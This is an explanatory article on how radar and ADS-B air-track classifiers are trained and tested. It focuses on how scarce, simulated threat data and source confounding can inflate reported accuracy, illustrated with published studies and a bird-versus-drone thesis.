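# Training and Test Data Asymmetry in Machine-Learned Air-Track Classifiers

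## What does an air-track classifier measure, and how does it learn?

An air-track classifier is a program that classifies an object on radar by type, such as airliner, light aircraft, drone or missile. Air-defence and airspace-surveillance centres use these programs because some aircraft transmit no identity and others may transmit a false one. Older radars sorted objects by speed and strength of echo. *A Survey on Detection, Classification, and Tracking of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2024) describes how newer radars also use finer features of the echo, and use machine learning for much of the sorting.

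A machine-learned classifier needs examples to learn from. Civil aircraft fly past radars every day, but missiles, hostile aircraft and attack drones (together, the threat class) seldom do, so engineers often simulate them instead. This imbalance affects both what the classifier learns and how far a good test score can be trusted.

### From echoes to tracks

A pulse radar sends out a short burst of radio energy and times the echo. Half the delay, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna beam gives the bearing and elevation. Movement towards or away from the radar also shifts the frequency of the echo. This Doppler shift is

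f = 2v cos α / λ

where v is the object's speed, α the angle between its direction of travel and the radar's line of sight, and λ the wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 cm, an aircraft flying straight at the radar at 200 m/s shifts the echo by 4,000 Hz. If it crosses at right angles the shift is zero, so one Doppler reading gives only part of the speed.

A single echo may not come from an aircraft, because hills, rain, birds and wind turbines also reflect radio waves. The receiver discards echoes below a threshold, and tracking software then works out which of the remaining detections belong to the same object, often with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the object's position at the next look, compares the prediction with the new detection, and corrects its estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. The resulting sequence of positions and velocities is an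 air track.

Classification is usually the last step in this chain (Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*), so errors in earlier steps affect it. If the tracker swaps the identities of two crossing aircraft, the classifier receives a track with a sharp turn that neither aircraft flew.

An ADS-B track looks much like a radar track, but its data comes from the aircraft, which fixes its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it with its velocity and an identity code. *Machine Learning Support for Radar-Based Surveillance Systems* (2021) compares the two data formats. An ADS-B record can include the aircraft type, operator, a military flag, origin and destination. A radar track has a track number, a measured position, a velocity that the tracker computed, and any classification the sensor adds. ADS-B is convenient for training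 because the record more or less includes the label, but it lacks the information carried by a radar echo. ADS-B data also has its own faults: spikes, duplicate messages, missing fields, and delays that make an aircraft appear to jump backwards.

ADS-B also depends on the aircraft's cooperation. Rawat, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 184 studies for *Review of Recent Trends in Sensing Methodologies and AI Techniques*, note that cost and compatibility keep ADS-B off some aircraft, that transponders are sometimes out of action, and that microlights and drones often carry none. Spoofers can also forge the broadcasts. In all these cases, the classifier has to rely on radar alone. The review groups radar signals into four kinds: motion, radar cross-section, micro-Doppler and range profiles.

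### Motion

Every surveillance radar supplies motion data. Classifiers commonly work on kinematic features, which are numbers computed over the whole track or over a short window that slides along it:

- Mean speed is the sum of the N speed values in the window divided by N.
- Speed variance is the average squared difference between each speed value and the mean. It is near zero in steady cruise.
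- Climb rate is the change in height divided by the time taken.
- Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by the time taken. Velocity has a direction, so a turn at constant speed counts as acceleration.
- Curvature is the change of heading per metre flown, which equals one divided by the turn radius.

An airliner flying at 200 m/s through a turn of 10 km radius follows a path with a curvature of 0.0001 per metre. Its sideways acceleration, speed squared times curvature, is 4 m/s², or about 0.4 g.

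These numbers depend on engine power, weight and wing design, which limit how fast an aircraft can fly, climb and turn. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues, 2022) lists top speeds of 736 m/s for fighters, 283 m/s for jet airliners, 93 m/s for helicopters and 29 m/s for rotor drones. But these limits help a classifier only when the aircraft flies near them. For example, a fighter cruising straight and level at 230 m/s has the kinematic features of an airliner.

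Researchers have found such overlap among other flying objects. Ahmad and colleagues warn that drones and birds share much of the same range of values, so a classifier that uses motion alone can perform fairly poorly. In *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025), a classifier with 96% overall accuracy sometimes split its confidence about 51% to 49% between quadcopter and helicopter, which hover, climb and descend in similar ways. Neither result involves missiles or airliners, but the difficulty is general because different machines can fly the same path.

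Noise makes this worse, and affects some quantities more than others. Suppose a radar fixes position every 5 seconds with a typical error of 50 m along each axis. Speed computed from two successive fixes then has an error of √2 × 50 / 5, or about 14 m/s. Acceleration computed from three fixes has an error of √6 × 50 / 25, or about 5 m/s², which is larger than the airliner's acceleration during its turn. A Kalman filter reduces these errors by using more fixes, but it also flattens short manoeuvres and registers them late.

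Short observations also make classification harder. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) classified eight kinds of simulated aircraft and missile from one-second segments of motion and radar cross-section data. Its programs confused some of these kinds, including bombers and airliners, partly because the simulation limited both to the same speeds (75 to 105 m/s) and turn rates. Real airliners cruise far faster, so the result is better evidence that overlapping inputs cause classification errors than of how often a classifier would mistake a real airliner for a bomber.

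### The echo

Radar cross-section (RCS) expresses how strongly an object reflects radar energy back towards the radar. Formally it is

σ = 4πR² |Es|² / |Ei|²

for very large distance R, where Ei is the field arriving at the object and Es the scattered field arriving back at the radar. The unit is the square metre. RCS depends on size, shape and material, and it separates extremes well: most commercial drones measure below 0.1 m², according to the 2024 survey by Khawaja and colleagues, while airliners are very large reflectors. But it also depends on viewing angle, frequency and polarisation. Since the power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the energy, and noise distorts the measurement accordingly.

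As an aircraft flies past, the viewing angle changes and its radar cross-section (RCS) fluctuates. A classifier can use that fluctuation as a signal. *The Design of the 1D CNN–GRU Network Based on the RCS* (2023) does this for six simulated missile classes, using RCS because a radar can obtain it quickly. In those simulations, missiles of identical shape produced different RCS curves on different trajectories, and each missile's curve differed at radar frequencies of 1, 3 and 10 GHz. An RCS history therefore depends on the object, its path and the radar.

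Micro-Doppler comes from parts of a target that move relative to its body. A propeller or rotor blade approaches the radar on one side of its circle and recedes on the other, which adds frequencies on both sides of the body's own Doppler shift. The 2022 survey by Khawaja and colleagues gives the example of a helicopter with four 7-metre blades turning four times a second. The blade tips move at 176 m/s, so at a radar wavelength of 10 cm the added frequencies extend about 3,500 Hz either side of the body's shift. Sixteen blades pass a given point each second, so the spectral lines are 16 Hz apart, and separating them takes at least a sixteenth of a second of observation. The compressor and turbine blades of a jet engine produce a similar effect, known as jet-engine modulation, when the radar has a line of sight into the intake or exhaust.

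This signal carries information about the number of blades, their length and how fast they rotate, but it is faint. Ahmad and colleagues put the echo from a drone's rotors 15 to 20 decibels below that of its body, or 30 to 100 times weaker, and plastic blades or blade guards can reduce it further. Roof fans and air-conditioning units also produce signals that resemble it. Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors for classification of Drones and Birds*, still call the method's reliability questionable when the signal is weak and data are scarce. Both works concern small drones. A larger propeller-driven attack drone should return more energy, but a missile without exposed moving parts has no such signature.

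A high-resolution range profile (HRRP) plots the strength of an object's echo against distance from the radar. The nose, wing roots, engines and tail appear as separate peaks if the radar can resolve them. The resolution equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth. In *Class Identification of Aircraft by Means of Artificial Neural Networks*, Jurado-Lucena, Montiel-Sanchez and colleagues (2011) used measurements of airliners at a bandwidth of 453.6 MHz, which gives cells of 33 cm. A Boeing 747 is 70.66 m long, but it occupied only about 50 m in one of their measured profiles because the radar viewed it obliquely.

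That foreshortening is the main problem with range profiles. When the aircraft turns, the peaks move, merge or disappear behind one another, and two different objects can produce similar profiles from certain angles. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) gave the classifier the viewing angle as an extra input, which raised accuracy by about 7% on average. In service the angle is not measured directly, but it can be estimated from the track as the object's heading minus its bearing from the radar. Their estimates, made with a Kalman filter, were typically within a few degrees. They tested ships and ground vehicles. The angle is harder to estimate for aircraft, because they bank and, in a crosswind, the nose does not point along the path.

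### Learning from labelled examples

Most track classifiers use supervised learning. Each training example consists of features (the numbers described above) and a label that gives the correct kind. The classifier is essentially a formula with many adjustable parameters that turns the features into a probability for each kind. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the average error over all the examples. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. This error is 0.05 when the probability is 95% and 3.0 when it is 5%. The classifier can learn any regularity in the examples that lowers the error, whether or not it relates to aerodynamics or danger.

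Because a flexible formula can fit its own training examples almost perfectly, developers keep some examples back and score the classifier on those. This is the held-out test. Bhutia and colleagues simulated 500 trajectories for each of their eight kinds and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. Their best single classifier labelled 81% of the one-second test pieces correctly; combining three classifiers, and carrying evidence forward from one second to the next, raised this to 88%. (Whether developers hold back random examples or whole recording days and sites can change such a score a good deal.)

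Accuracy, the share of all examples labelled correctly, is the figure that papers quote most readily and the one that hides most. Take an invented set of 1,000 tracks, 20 of them threats:

| True kind | Labelled civil | Labelled threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 950 | 30 | 980 |
| Threat | 5 | 15 | 20 |

This confusion table shows 30 false alarms and 5 missed threats. Accuracy is 965 out of 1,000, or 96.5%, but a program that labelled every track civil would reach 98% without finding any threats. Precision, the share of threat labels that are right, is 15 out of 45, or 33%. Recall, the share of real threats found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.46 here.

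A real test set can lack one of the classes entirely. Jurado-Lucena and colleagues trained networks on simulated profiles of airliners and unmanned aircraft, then tested them on 1,494 measured profiles, all from airliners. The two-class networks labelled every profile correctly. The test therefore produced no false alarms, but it could not measure recall for unmanned aircraft, the class a defender would worry about.

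The definition of a correct answer also matters. When Bhutia and colleagues scored whole trajectories, they let their program answer "bomber or airliner" and counted that as correct for either. This is a sensible way to express doubt, but counting it as correct hides whether the program can tell a bomber from an airliner, and an air-defence decision might depend on that distinction.

### Kind and identity

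Jurado-Lucena and colleagues distinguish an aircraft's type (Boeing 747), its class (airliner) and its group (friendly, neutral or hostile). Even a classifier that always identified type and class correctly could not reliably determine group from them, because two opposing air forces may fly the same fighter and a hijacked airliner may be hostile. Transponder systems for identification friend or foe (IFF) solve only part of this problem. A correct coded reply confirms a friend, but an aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, a neutral, or a friend with a broken transponder.

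Some systems therefore add a step to estimate intent. In the simulated engagements of Bhutia and colleagues, one program estimates the kind of object, and another combines that estimate with whether the object is closing and whether it is pointing at the defending aircraft. A fighter that does both is classified as hostile, while an airliner that does both is classified as suspicious, whatever its pilot intends. If the first program cannot distinguish between a bomber and an airliner, the object moves up to a middle threat level, and on the same course it then fits the written definitions of both suspicious and hostile. Because simulated trajectories have no actual intent, the reported accuracy of 93% for intent measures agreement with labels that such rules produced.

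A classifier's output is one of several inputs, along with IFF replies, ADS-B and whatever cameras and operators can add. It often determines which objects get attention first. In the drone-surveillance systems that Ahmad and colleagues review, a drone label can direct a camera to the object, and a confirmed intruder near an airport can close the airspace. Ahmad and colleagues therefore want classifiers to output a confidence for each kind of object, so that operators can treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones. This matters because there are so many tracks to classify. One drone-surveillance radar with a range of 7.5 km formed an average of 6,532 tracks an hour at a national airport, mostly from birds, vehicles and other harmless objects. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of them, operators would face about 65 alarms an hour.

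## Where do the civil and the threat examples come from?

Civil examples mostly come from archives of ADS-B broadcasts. Threat examples come from a few military recordings and, far more often, from simulation. The two supplies differ in size, and developers can trust the archived civil tracks more because they are close to paths that airliners actually flew, while a simulated missile's track depends on the programmer's equations.

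### Civil flights from open archives

The OpenSky Network, a non-profit group that gathers aircraft transmissions from volunteers' receivers, runs one such archive. The network began with eight receivers in Switzerland and Germany and now has more than 7,000 worldwide (Sun, Olive and colleagues, *OpenSky Report 2025*, 2025). Universities can use its records for free.

An ADS-B broadcast contains little information about the kind of aircraft that sent it, but it does contain a 24-bit address unique to the airframe. A researcher can look up this address in a register to find the model and operator, and use them to label every flight the aircraft makes.

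*Classi-Fly* (Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues, 2019) used this method for the research agency of the Swiss armed forces. It combined official registers, plane-spotters' databases and flight-tracking websites into a list of about 2.2 million addresses. It then took the 87,000 aircraft that OpenSky's receivers had picked up in January 2018, sorted them into eight categories, and collected up to 50 flights for each aircraft selected.

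| Category | Aircraft | Flights | Flights per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | 1,000 | 48,590 | 49 |
| Business jets | 1,000 | 36,119 | 36 |
| Small utility aircraft | 440 | 16,071 | 37 |
| Civil surveillance aircraft | 403 | 15,384 | 38 |
| Military transports | 768 | 27,808 | 36 |
| Military trainers | 1,080 | 23,778 | 22 |
| Military tankers | 402 | 7,657 | 19 |
| Fighters | 921 | 6,918 | 8 |
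| Total | 6,014 | 182,325 | 30 |

The team wanted about 1,000 aircraft in each category. There were enough airliners and business jets to pick 1,000 of each at random, but the team had to take all 921 fighters it could identify. Those fighters are about 1% of the original 87,000 aircraft and 15% of the aircraft in the finished dataset, but they supply less than 4% of the flights.

Dästner and colleagues (2021) found a similar shortage of military examples in data from another archive, ADS-B Exchange, where the military share varied from day to day between about 1% and 3%. They trained a program to separate military from civil aircraft by motion and location, and repeated the military examples during training to compensate. The program labelled only 60% to 70% of each class correctly.

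One reason for the shortage is that many military aircraft do not broadcast their positions. Using more than 700 receivers, Schäfer, Strohmeier and colleagues (2017) found in *OpenSky Report 2017* that 42.9% of military aircraft were equipped with ADS-B, considerably below the civil share, though the figure is now nine years old. Security is a large part of the explanation. The US Government Accountability Office warned that adversaries could use the broadcasts to track a military aircraft's precise position and study its past flights. Funk (2026), in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*, reports that the US Army helicopter that collided with an airliner near Washington in January 2025 was flying without ADS-B Out for security reasons, even though it was on a training flight. In November 2026, lawmakers had still not settled what new rules should apply to military aircraft.

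The fighters in these archives are therefore mainly Eurofighters, Tornados, F-15s and F-16s whose operators were willing to broadcast. Most of those flights were probably routine, so they can show how fighters move between bases and training areas, but they are weak evidence of how a hostile fighter approaches a target. Missiles do not broadcast ADS-B.

### A flight history and a live track

Classi-Fly's headline accuracy is 88%, but the program classifies an aircraft from its flight history. An air-defence operator has only a single track that is still growing.

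The program builds one description of each aircraft from all its recorded flights. It uses 12 quantities, including flight duration, area covered, altitude, and speed and acceleration in several directions. For each quantity, the researchers took the values from a random sample of 9,880 aircraft and divided them into ten bins with equal numbers of values. They calculated what share of each aircraft's values fell into each bin, which gave 120 numbers per aircraft. An airliner with 50 flights might have 30% of its flight durations in one bin and 20% in the next, but an aircraft with only one recorded flight has 100% in a single bin, however long its flights usually are.

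Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the history. It was 61% with no minimum number of flights per aircraft, passed 80% with a minimum of five and 85% with 30, and reached 88.1% with 50.

Raising the minimum number of flights makes the description of each aircraft steadier, but it also removes aircraft with short histories, many of which are fighters. The 921 fighters made 6,918 flights in total, so at most 230 of them can have 30 or more flights (6,918 / 30), and at most 138 can have 50 or more. A minimum of 50 therefore removes at least 85% of the fighters. The 88% applies to aircraft that fly and broadcast often, and a defender is likely to worry more about the others.

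The aircraft in the full dataset had 30 flights each on average, so 61% is not the accuracy for a single flight either. A live track also lacks information that even one completed flight provides, because its duration and the area it will cover are unknown until it ends. Researchers need the 24-bit address to link one flight with the next, and this method doesn't work for an aircraft that broadcasts nothing.

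Luopajärvi's Finnish master's thesis, *Selitettävän tekoälyn käyttö lentoliikenteen luokittelussa koneoppimismenetelmillä* (2022), came closer to the operational task by classifying OpenSky flights one at a time. The best of its three programs was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It labelled 89% of the test flights correctly across 14 categories. But fighters made only 43 of the 20,228 flights in the dataset, and only nine of those were in the test set. The random forest identified six of the nine, and the other two programs identified two and three. Each of these test flights changes fighter recall by 11 percentage points.

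Luopajärvi's features also covered each flight from its first recorded point to its last, so the test did not measure how well a program could classify a flight after the first minute. The coordinates of those two points were among the most influential inputs, and a program can learn from them where an air force trains without learning how its aircraft fly.

### Why threat examples are scarce

Hostile missiles are rare, and radar recordings of them come without labels. Armed forces can record their own missiles and aircraft, but they have good reason to keep the recordings secret, because a published signature would help an opponent recognise the missile and could reveal how well the radar performs. *Radar Target Recognition Based on Machine Learning* describes the radar cross-sections of missiles in any state's arsenal as top secret. Motyka, Nasalska and colleagues published it in 2023,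 when Ukraine was under regular missile attack, but they still had to use calculated values.

*Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) also describes measured defence data as scarce. Its own dataset is a large exception, but it contains ships. A coastal radar recorded more than 900,000 range profiles of over 700 vessels in several months, and each profile comes with the ship's identity number, length and width, so nobody had to identify the ships afterwards. Engineers could label radar echoes from airliners in much the same way by matching them to ADS-B broadcasts. Hostile aircraft do not broadcast ADS-B, so this method would add civil examples to a dataset but no threat examples.

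### Simulated trajectories and signatures

Researchers fill the gap by simulating either a threat's path or its radar echo. To simulate a path, they choose properties such as launch speed and angle, then solve the equations of motion step by step to get position and velocity over time. In *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) used a single script to generate 8,000 ballistic-missile trajectories this way. The dataset illustrates how easily simulated examples can be produced, although the neural network trained on it is not a track classifier. It estimates a missile's properties from its trajectory, and it estimated some much better than others, partly because of ambiguities in the problem itself.

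To simulate an echo, engineers usually start with a three-dimensional computer model of the object. Electromagnetic software calculates how the model reflects radio waves at each frequency and viewing angle. A Fourier transform then converts the response across frequencies into a range profile.

Motyka and colleagues used calculated radar cross-sections of two cruise missiles, the AGM-86C and the Taurus KEPD 350. For each missile, they had values at two radar frequencies and two polarisations from 361 viewing directions, spaced half a degree apart from nose to tail. Their decision tree identified the missile correctly in 84.5% of test cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The dataset contained no aircraft, so the test could not produce a false alarm.

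Türe and Paker (2026), in *Air Target Classification Using High-Resolution Range Profiles and Deep/Machine Learning Techniques*, simulated a wider range of targets: five missiles, several fighters, and three common aircraft (the An-26, the Yak-42 and the Cessna Citation). They checked the simulation against published measurements only for the common aircraft, which gives some confidence in the method but much less in any particular missile model. They also found that larger objects were generally easier to classify, which is a disadvantage for missiles. With a bandwidth of 400 MHz, each range cell is 37.5 cm long, so a Yak-42 seen from the front covers nearly 100 cells, while a 1.6-metre Hellfire missile covers four or five.

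Other recent papers use both simulated military aircraft and measured civil ones. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,661 measured profiles of five airliner types, from the Bombardier CRJ900 to the Boeing 777, and 22,806 simulated profiles of six military types, including the F-22 fighter and the B-2 bomber. *Teaching Large Language Models to See in Radar* (Bi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses measured profiles of three transport and business aircraft and simulated profiles of 12 types, including the F-15 and F-18 fighters.

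Both teams used the two sets separately in training and scoring. Sun, Wang and colleagues' network reached 97.3% accuracy on the measured airliners and 97.2% on the simulated military aircraft, under the kinds of jamming used in training. Neither figure measures how well the network would distinguish an airliner from a fighter, because it was never trained or tested on both sets together.

In the jamming study, military examples outnumber civil ones four to one. This ratio is easy to arrange with simulated examples. Bi and colleagues' settings produced 52,844 profiles for each simulated type. But the 3,801 basic F-22 samples in the jamming study were all calculated from a computer model, so more samples would cover more viewing angles without adding any information about how a real F-22 differs from the model.

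The measured civil data may also be less varied than one would expect from the number of papers. Bi and colleagues list their three measured types as "An-62", "Yark-42" and Cessna Citation, recorded at 5.52 GHz with a bandwidth of 400 MHz. Türe and Paker list three common aircraft and a radar setting that almost match these, so the first two names are probably misprints. Both papers may well use the same recordings of three aircraft.

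### Recordings of real weapons

Some defence companies do have real recordings. *Improving classification of ballistic, non-cooperative radar targets* (Tennebø, 2022) used radar tracks from live firings of mortars, guns and rockets. The tracks belonged to Tennebø's employer, Saab, whose radars locate enemy artillery by tracking its projectiles. Saab had recorded more than 200,000 tracks over many years, but only 2,259 of them, about 1%, were usable.

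Most of the loss came from labelling and record-keeping. Many tracks had no reliable record of what the crew had fired. Others were duplicates, came from birds, helicopters or weather, or mixed up several projectiles in the air together. File formats had also changed, so Tennebø kept only tracks from the third generation of the radar. Establishing the correct labels meant searching old trial plans and reports and interviewing people who had taken part.

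The remaining examples were split very unevenly among the classes. There were 892 tracks of heavy gun shells and 836 of heavy mortar bombs, but only 37 of light gun shells and 16 of heavy rockets, and all 16 rockets came from a single series of firings. Tennebø's best program classified the six kinds of projectile with 98.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for Saab's existing method. This accuracy does not transfer to air tracks, because artillery projectiles follow ballistic paths and the dataset has no civil class. Air-track classifiers do have the same labelling problem, because a recording of a real threat is useful for training only if somebody knows what the radar was tracking.

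The table compares these datasets with two from the previous section.

| Study | Real examples | Simulated examples | How the study used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strohmeier and colleagues | 182,325 ADS-B flights, civil and military | None | Real data only |
| Sun, Wang and colleagues | 5,661 range profiles of five airliner types | 22,806 range profiles of six military types | Trained and scored apart |
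| Bi and colleagues | Range profiles of three transport and business aircraft | 52,844 range profiles for each of 12 types, including fighters | Trained and scored apart |
| Türe and Paker | Published profiles of three common aircraft, as a check only | Range profiles of missiles, fighters and three common aircraft | Simulated data only |
| Jurado-Lucena and colleagues | 1,494 range profiles of airliners | Range profiles of airliners and unmanned aircraft | Trained on simulated, tested on real |
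| Bhutia and colleagues | None | 4,000 trajectories of eight kinds of aircraft and missile | Simulated data only |
| Motyka and colleagues | None | Radar cross-sections of two cruise missiles from 722 directions in total | Simulated data only |
| Tennebø | 2,259 radar tracks of artillery projectiles | None | Real data only |

None of these studies trains a single classifier on both real civil aircraft and simulated threats. A developer who has only such data might well do so, and the classifier could then predict the class by recognising where the data came from, a problem called source confounding. The source would be very easy to recognise in Bi and colleagues' data, where measured profiles have 306 range cells and simulated ones have 984.

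The table also contains no measurements of attack drones. Much of the open work on drones uses small quadcopters, which researchers can buy and fly. But a quadcopter hovering near a radar is a poor substitute for a larger, propeller-driven drone flying a long way towards a target.

### Gaps in the civil data

Civil data are plentiful, but they cover airline traffic better than unusual flights. Some aircraft are missing because they do not broadcast. US rules require ADS-B in crowded airspace, as Funk notes, but a light aircraft that stays away from busy airports may not need it. Classi-Fly leaves out gliders, ultralights and drones. Luopajärvi's dataset has 4,866 airline flights but only 63 in its "general" category, which covers private flights, flying schools and anything that did not fit elsewhere. Luopajärvi could have found more of these by searching for other operators, so the shortage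 is partly due to how the dataset was built.

Receivers also miss many low flights. ADS-B signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the curvature of the Earth limits their range. For a receiver near the ground, the maximum distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. This gives about 410 km for an airliner at 10,000 m, but only 71 km for a light aircraft at 300 m. The area covered grows with the square of the distance, so it is only 3% as large at 300 m as at 10,000 m. Hills and buildings reduce coverage further.

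Volunteers tend to put receivers in populated places where people can afford them. Sun, Olive and colleagues describe large gaps over the oceans, the global South and thinly populated areas. Most receivers added between 2018 and 2025 improved low-altitude reception in regions that already had coverage, such as Europe and the United States. To fill some of the gaps, OpenSky has added data from ADS-C, a system in which aircraft report their position to air traffic control by satellite. But ADS-C reports usually come every 10 to 15 minutes, compared with every 0.5 to 2 seconds for ADS-B, so an aircraft can complete a turn between two reports. Most of the aircraft sending them are long-haul jets in cruise, so the added data widen geographic coverage mainly with a kind of flight that archives already have in abundance.

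Poor receiver coverage can also leave part of a flight unrecorded. Luopajärvi's random forest identified only 26% of military surveillance flights, although these aircraft often circle an area in a distinctive way. Luopajärvi suggests that receivers may have picked up only the journey to the area, when the aircraft flies straight like any other. The same could happen with a civil survey flight or a police patrol.

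Many datasets draw on only a few regions. Nearly half the aircraft in Classi-Fly (48.5%) have American registrations, and another 13.6% have German ones. *FlowATC* (2026), a study of flight-path prediction, uses only aircraft within 60 nautical miles of a point in San Francisco Bay. Its traffic is a good mix, with light aircraft making up 32%, but local airports, terrain and routes influence every track.

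The registers that supply the labels also have errors and omissions. Strohmeier and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of aircraft with transponders appear in no public database, typically because their country has no open register. They ran their program on 1,066 such aircraft, and it reached a confidence score of at least 0.5 for only 52% of them. Newer records confirmed 305 of its 316 airliner labels, and the other 11 aircraft were large business jets. The United States dominates the labelled dataset but was not among the eight most common countries of registration for the aircraft without records. Training only on aircraft with records therefore underrepresents countries that publish none.

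Even a correct register entry gives only the model and the operator, so researchers have to infer the purpose of the flight. A Cessna 182 may belong to a private pilot or to a police surveillance unit, and Strohmeier and colleagues inspected the tracks by hand to tell the two apart. The labels therefore depend partly on the same evidence that the classifier uses, which may make its accuracy on these groups look better than it is. Luopajärvi labelled flights by the operator's main business and left out those whose purpose remained unclear. Luopajärvi also excluded a further 1,421 flights, 7% of the total, from training and testing as "unknown". Scheduled airline flights are unlikely to be among them, so cleaning the labels in this way probably removes some of the unusual civil flights that a classifier most needs to learn from.

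## What does a classifier learn when one class is real and the other simulated?

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on measured tracks of civil aircraft and simulated tracks of missiles. If the developer changed only the label names, from "civil" and "threat" to "measured" and "simulated", training would produce the same classifier. Under source confounding, one therefore cannot tell from the training data whether the task is to recognise missiles or simulator output.

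### How the source gives away the class

The problem builds up in four steps:

1. Every way of producing a track leaves traces. A radar track contains measurement noise, gaps where the radar missed the aircraft, and smoothing from the tracking software. A simulated track has none of these unless the programmer adds them, and the added noise may not behave like the real thing.
2. If each class has its own source, each of these traces predicts the class. A trace that appears in every example from one source predicts it perfectly.
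3. A trace present in every example can lower the training error more than a real difference in motion that shows up only when the aircraft turns or climbs, so the classifier may learn the trace instead.
4. A random held-out test draws on the same two sources, so the trace predicts the class just as well there, and the score is high.

In service, tracks of every class come from the live radar. The trace left by the data source then carries no information about class, but the classifier still responds to it.

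Differences in sampling are easy to overlook. The *FlowATC* collection program requests aircraft positions every 2 seconds, while a simulator may record one every hundredth of a second. Even if the developer thins the simulated track to match, its points will be perfectly regular, with none missing.

Data cleaning can also leave patterns that a classifier learns. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) used a month of OpenSky flights. It discarded tracks with more than 20% of their altitude reports missing, filled smaller gaps with straight lines, and removed tracks with sudden jumps in altitude or very high rates of climb or descent. This made sense for testing collision-avoidance equipment on realistic flights. But if someone trained a threat classifier with these flights as the civil class, steep climbs and descents would occur only among the threats.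 The classifier could then treat an airliner's emergency descent as a sign of a missile.

### One pigeon and a simulated quadcopter

Tsakirakis (2022), in *Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars*, trained classifiers to distinguish birds from small quadcopters. The design is relevant here because the data for the harmless class, birds, were measured, while the quadcopter data came from a simulator. The work is a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology and the radar manufacturer Thales Nederland, and its percentages don't apply to missiles and airliners.

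The drone tracks came from a mathematical model of a quadcopter. A script generated random waypoints, the model flew between them under automatic control, and the simulator recorded its position and velocity every 0.01 seconds. The bird tracks came from a GPS logger that recorded the position of a single pigeon in Germany every second over many days. Tsakirakis chose this pigeon because its data included altitude, which most available bird datasets lacked.

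Tsakirakis cut the pigeon's record into 250 segments of 30 seconds and generated 250 drone flights of 34 seconds, then thinned both sets to one point every 1, 2 or 4 seconds to imitate a radar's update rate. Training used a random 400 of the 500 tracks, and testing used the other 100.

The thesis used two simple classifiers: a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour program that gives each track the majority label of the training tracks most similar to it. With all the kinematic features together, both scored 100%. Tsakirakis then tried the features one at a time. These are the average scores over five runs, with points 2 seconds apart:

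| Feature used alone | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean acceleration | 100% | 100% |
| Variation in acceleration | 99.8% | 100% |
| Variation in speed | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Curvature | 95.0% | 96.6% |
| Mean heading | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Mean displacement | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| Mean speed | 71.6% | 80.2% |

Mean acceleration alone was enough to label every test track correctly in all ten runs. Tsakirakis attributes this to differences in manoeuvring. The simulated drones turned sharply and often, at speeds from 14 to 30 m/s, while the pigeon flew nearly straight at 16 to 19 m/s. Tsakirakis calls the 100% accuracy "too optimistic", because real birds and drones have similar average accelerations.

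This explanation is plausible. Raw noise cannot explain the result, because noise in a GPS track normally adds apparent acceleration, and the pigeon's tracks had less acceleration than the noise-free drone tracks. But the drone's sharp turns came from the random waypoint script. A drone surveying a field or flying straight to a target would not make them, and a pigeon circling its loft would not fly straight.

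The score cannot show whether the classifier relied on manoeuvre, the choice of waypoints or the data source, because all three changed together. Every drone track combined a quadcopter's dynamics, random waypoints and simulator output, while every bird track combined a pigeon's dynamics, that pigeon's own journeys and a GPS logger, which may have smoothed its readings.

Further experiments could test whether the choice of path, the quadcopter's dynamics or the data source produced the original score. One would give the simulated quadcopter the pigeon's own path as its waypoints. If accuracy then fell to about 50%, the choice of path was the cause. If accuracy stayed high, the cause would have to be the dynamics or the data source. Flying a real quadcopter along that path with the same model of GPS logger would help to distinguish these two.

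The formula for mean acceleration adds another uncertainty. It averages (next velocity − present velocity) / time step over the track. If the points are evenly spaced, the intermediate velocities cancel, leaving only (last velocity − first velocity) / duration. A feature calculated this way would contain no information about turns in the middle of the flight, and might simply reflect the state in which each simulation starts. The velocities would not cancel if the program took the size of each change before averaging. Tsakirakis's explanation about sharp turns suggests that it did, but the formula omits that step.

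The thesis also tested shorter flights. Accuracy was around 98% for durations from 4 to 30 seconds, and slightly higher at 4 seconds. A classifier that recognises flight behaviour should normally improve as it sees more of the flight. The flat result suggests that some difference between the classes was present almost all the time, which could be constant manoeuvring or a trace of whether the track was real or simulated.

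Tsakirakis then moved to real tracks from a portable Thales surveillance radar. These had no altitude data, and they had no labels because nobody had watched the sky throughout the several days of recording. Some came from pedestrians, cars and sea waves, which Tsakirakis tried to remove using limits on speed, radar cross-section and other quantities. This left 3,358 tracks.

Tsakirakis kept only heading and curvature for this stage, judging that acceleration, speed and displacement would not be useful without altitude. This excluded mean acceleration, the feature that had scored 100%. A clustering program then sorted the tracks into 17 groups by similarity. Tsakirakis picked out 452 tracks whose echoes contained a wide spread of velocities, a likely sign of rotor blades, and labelled any group that contained some of these presumed drones as drones and the rest as birds.

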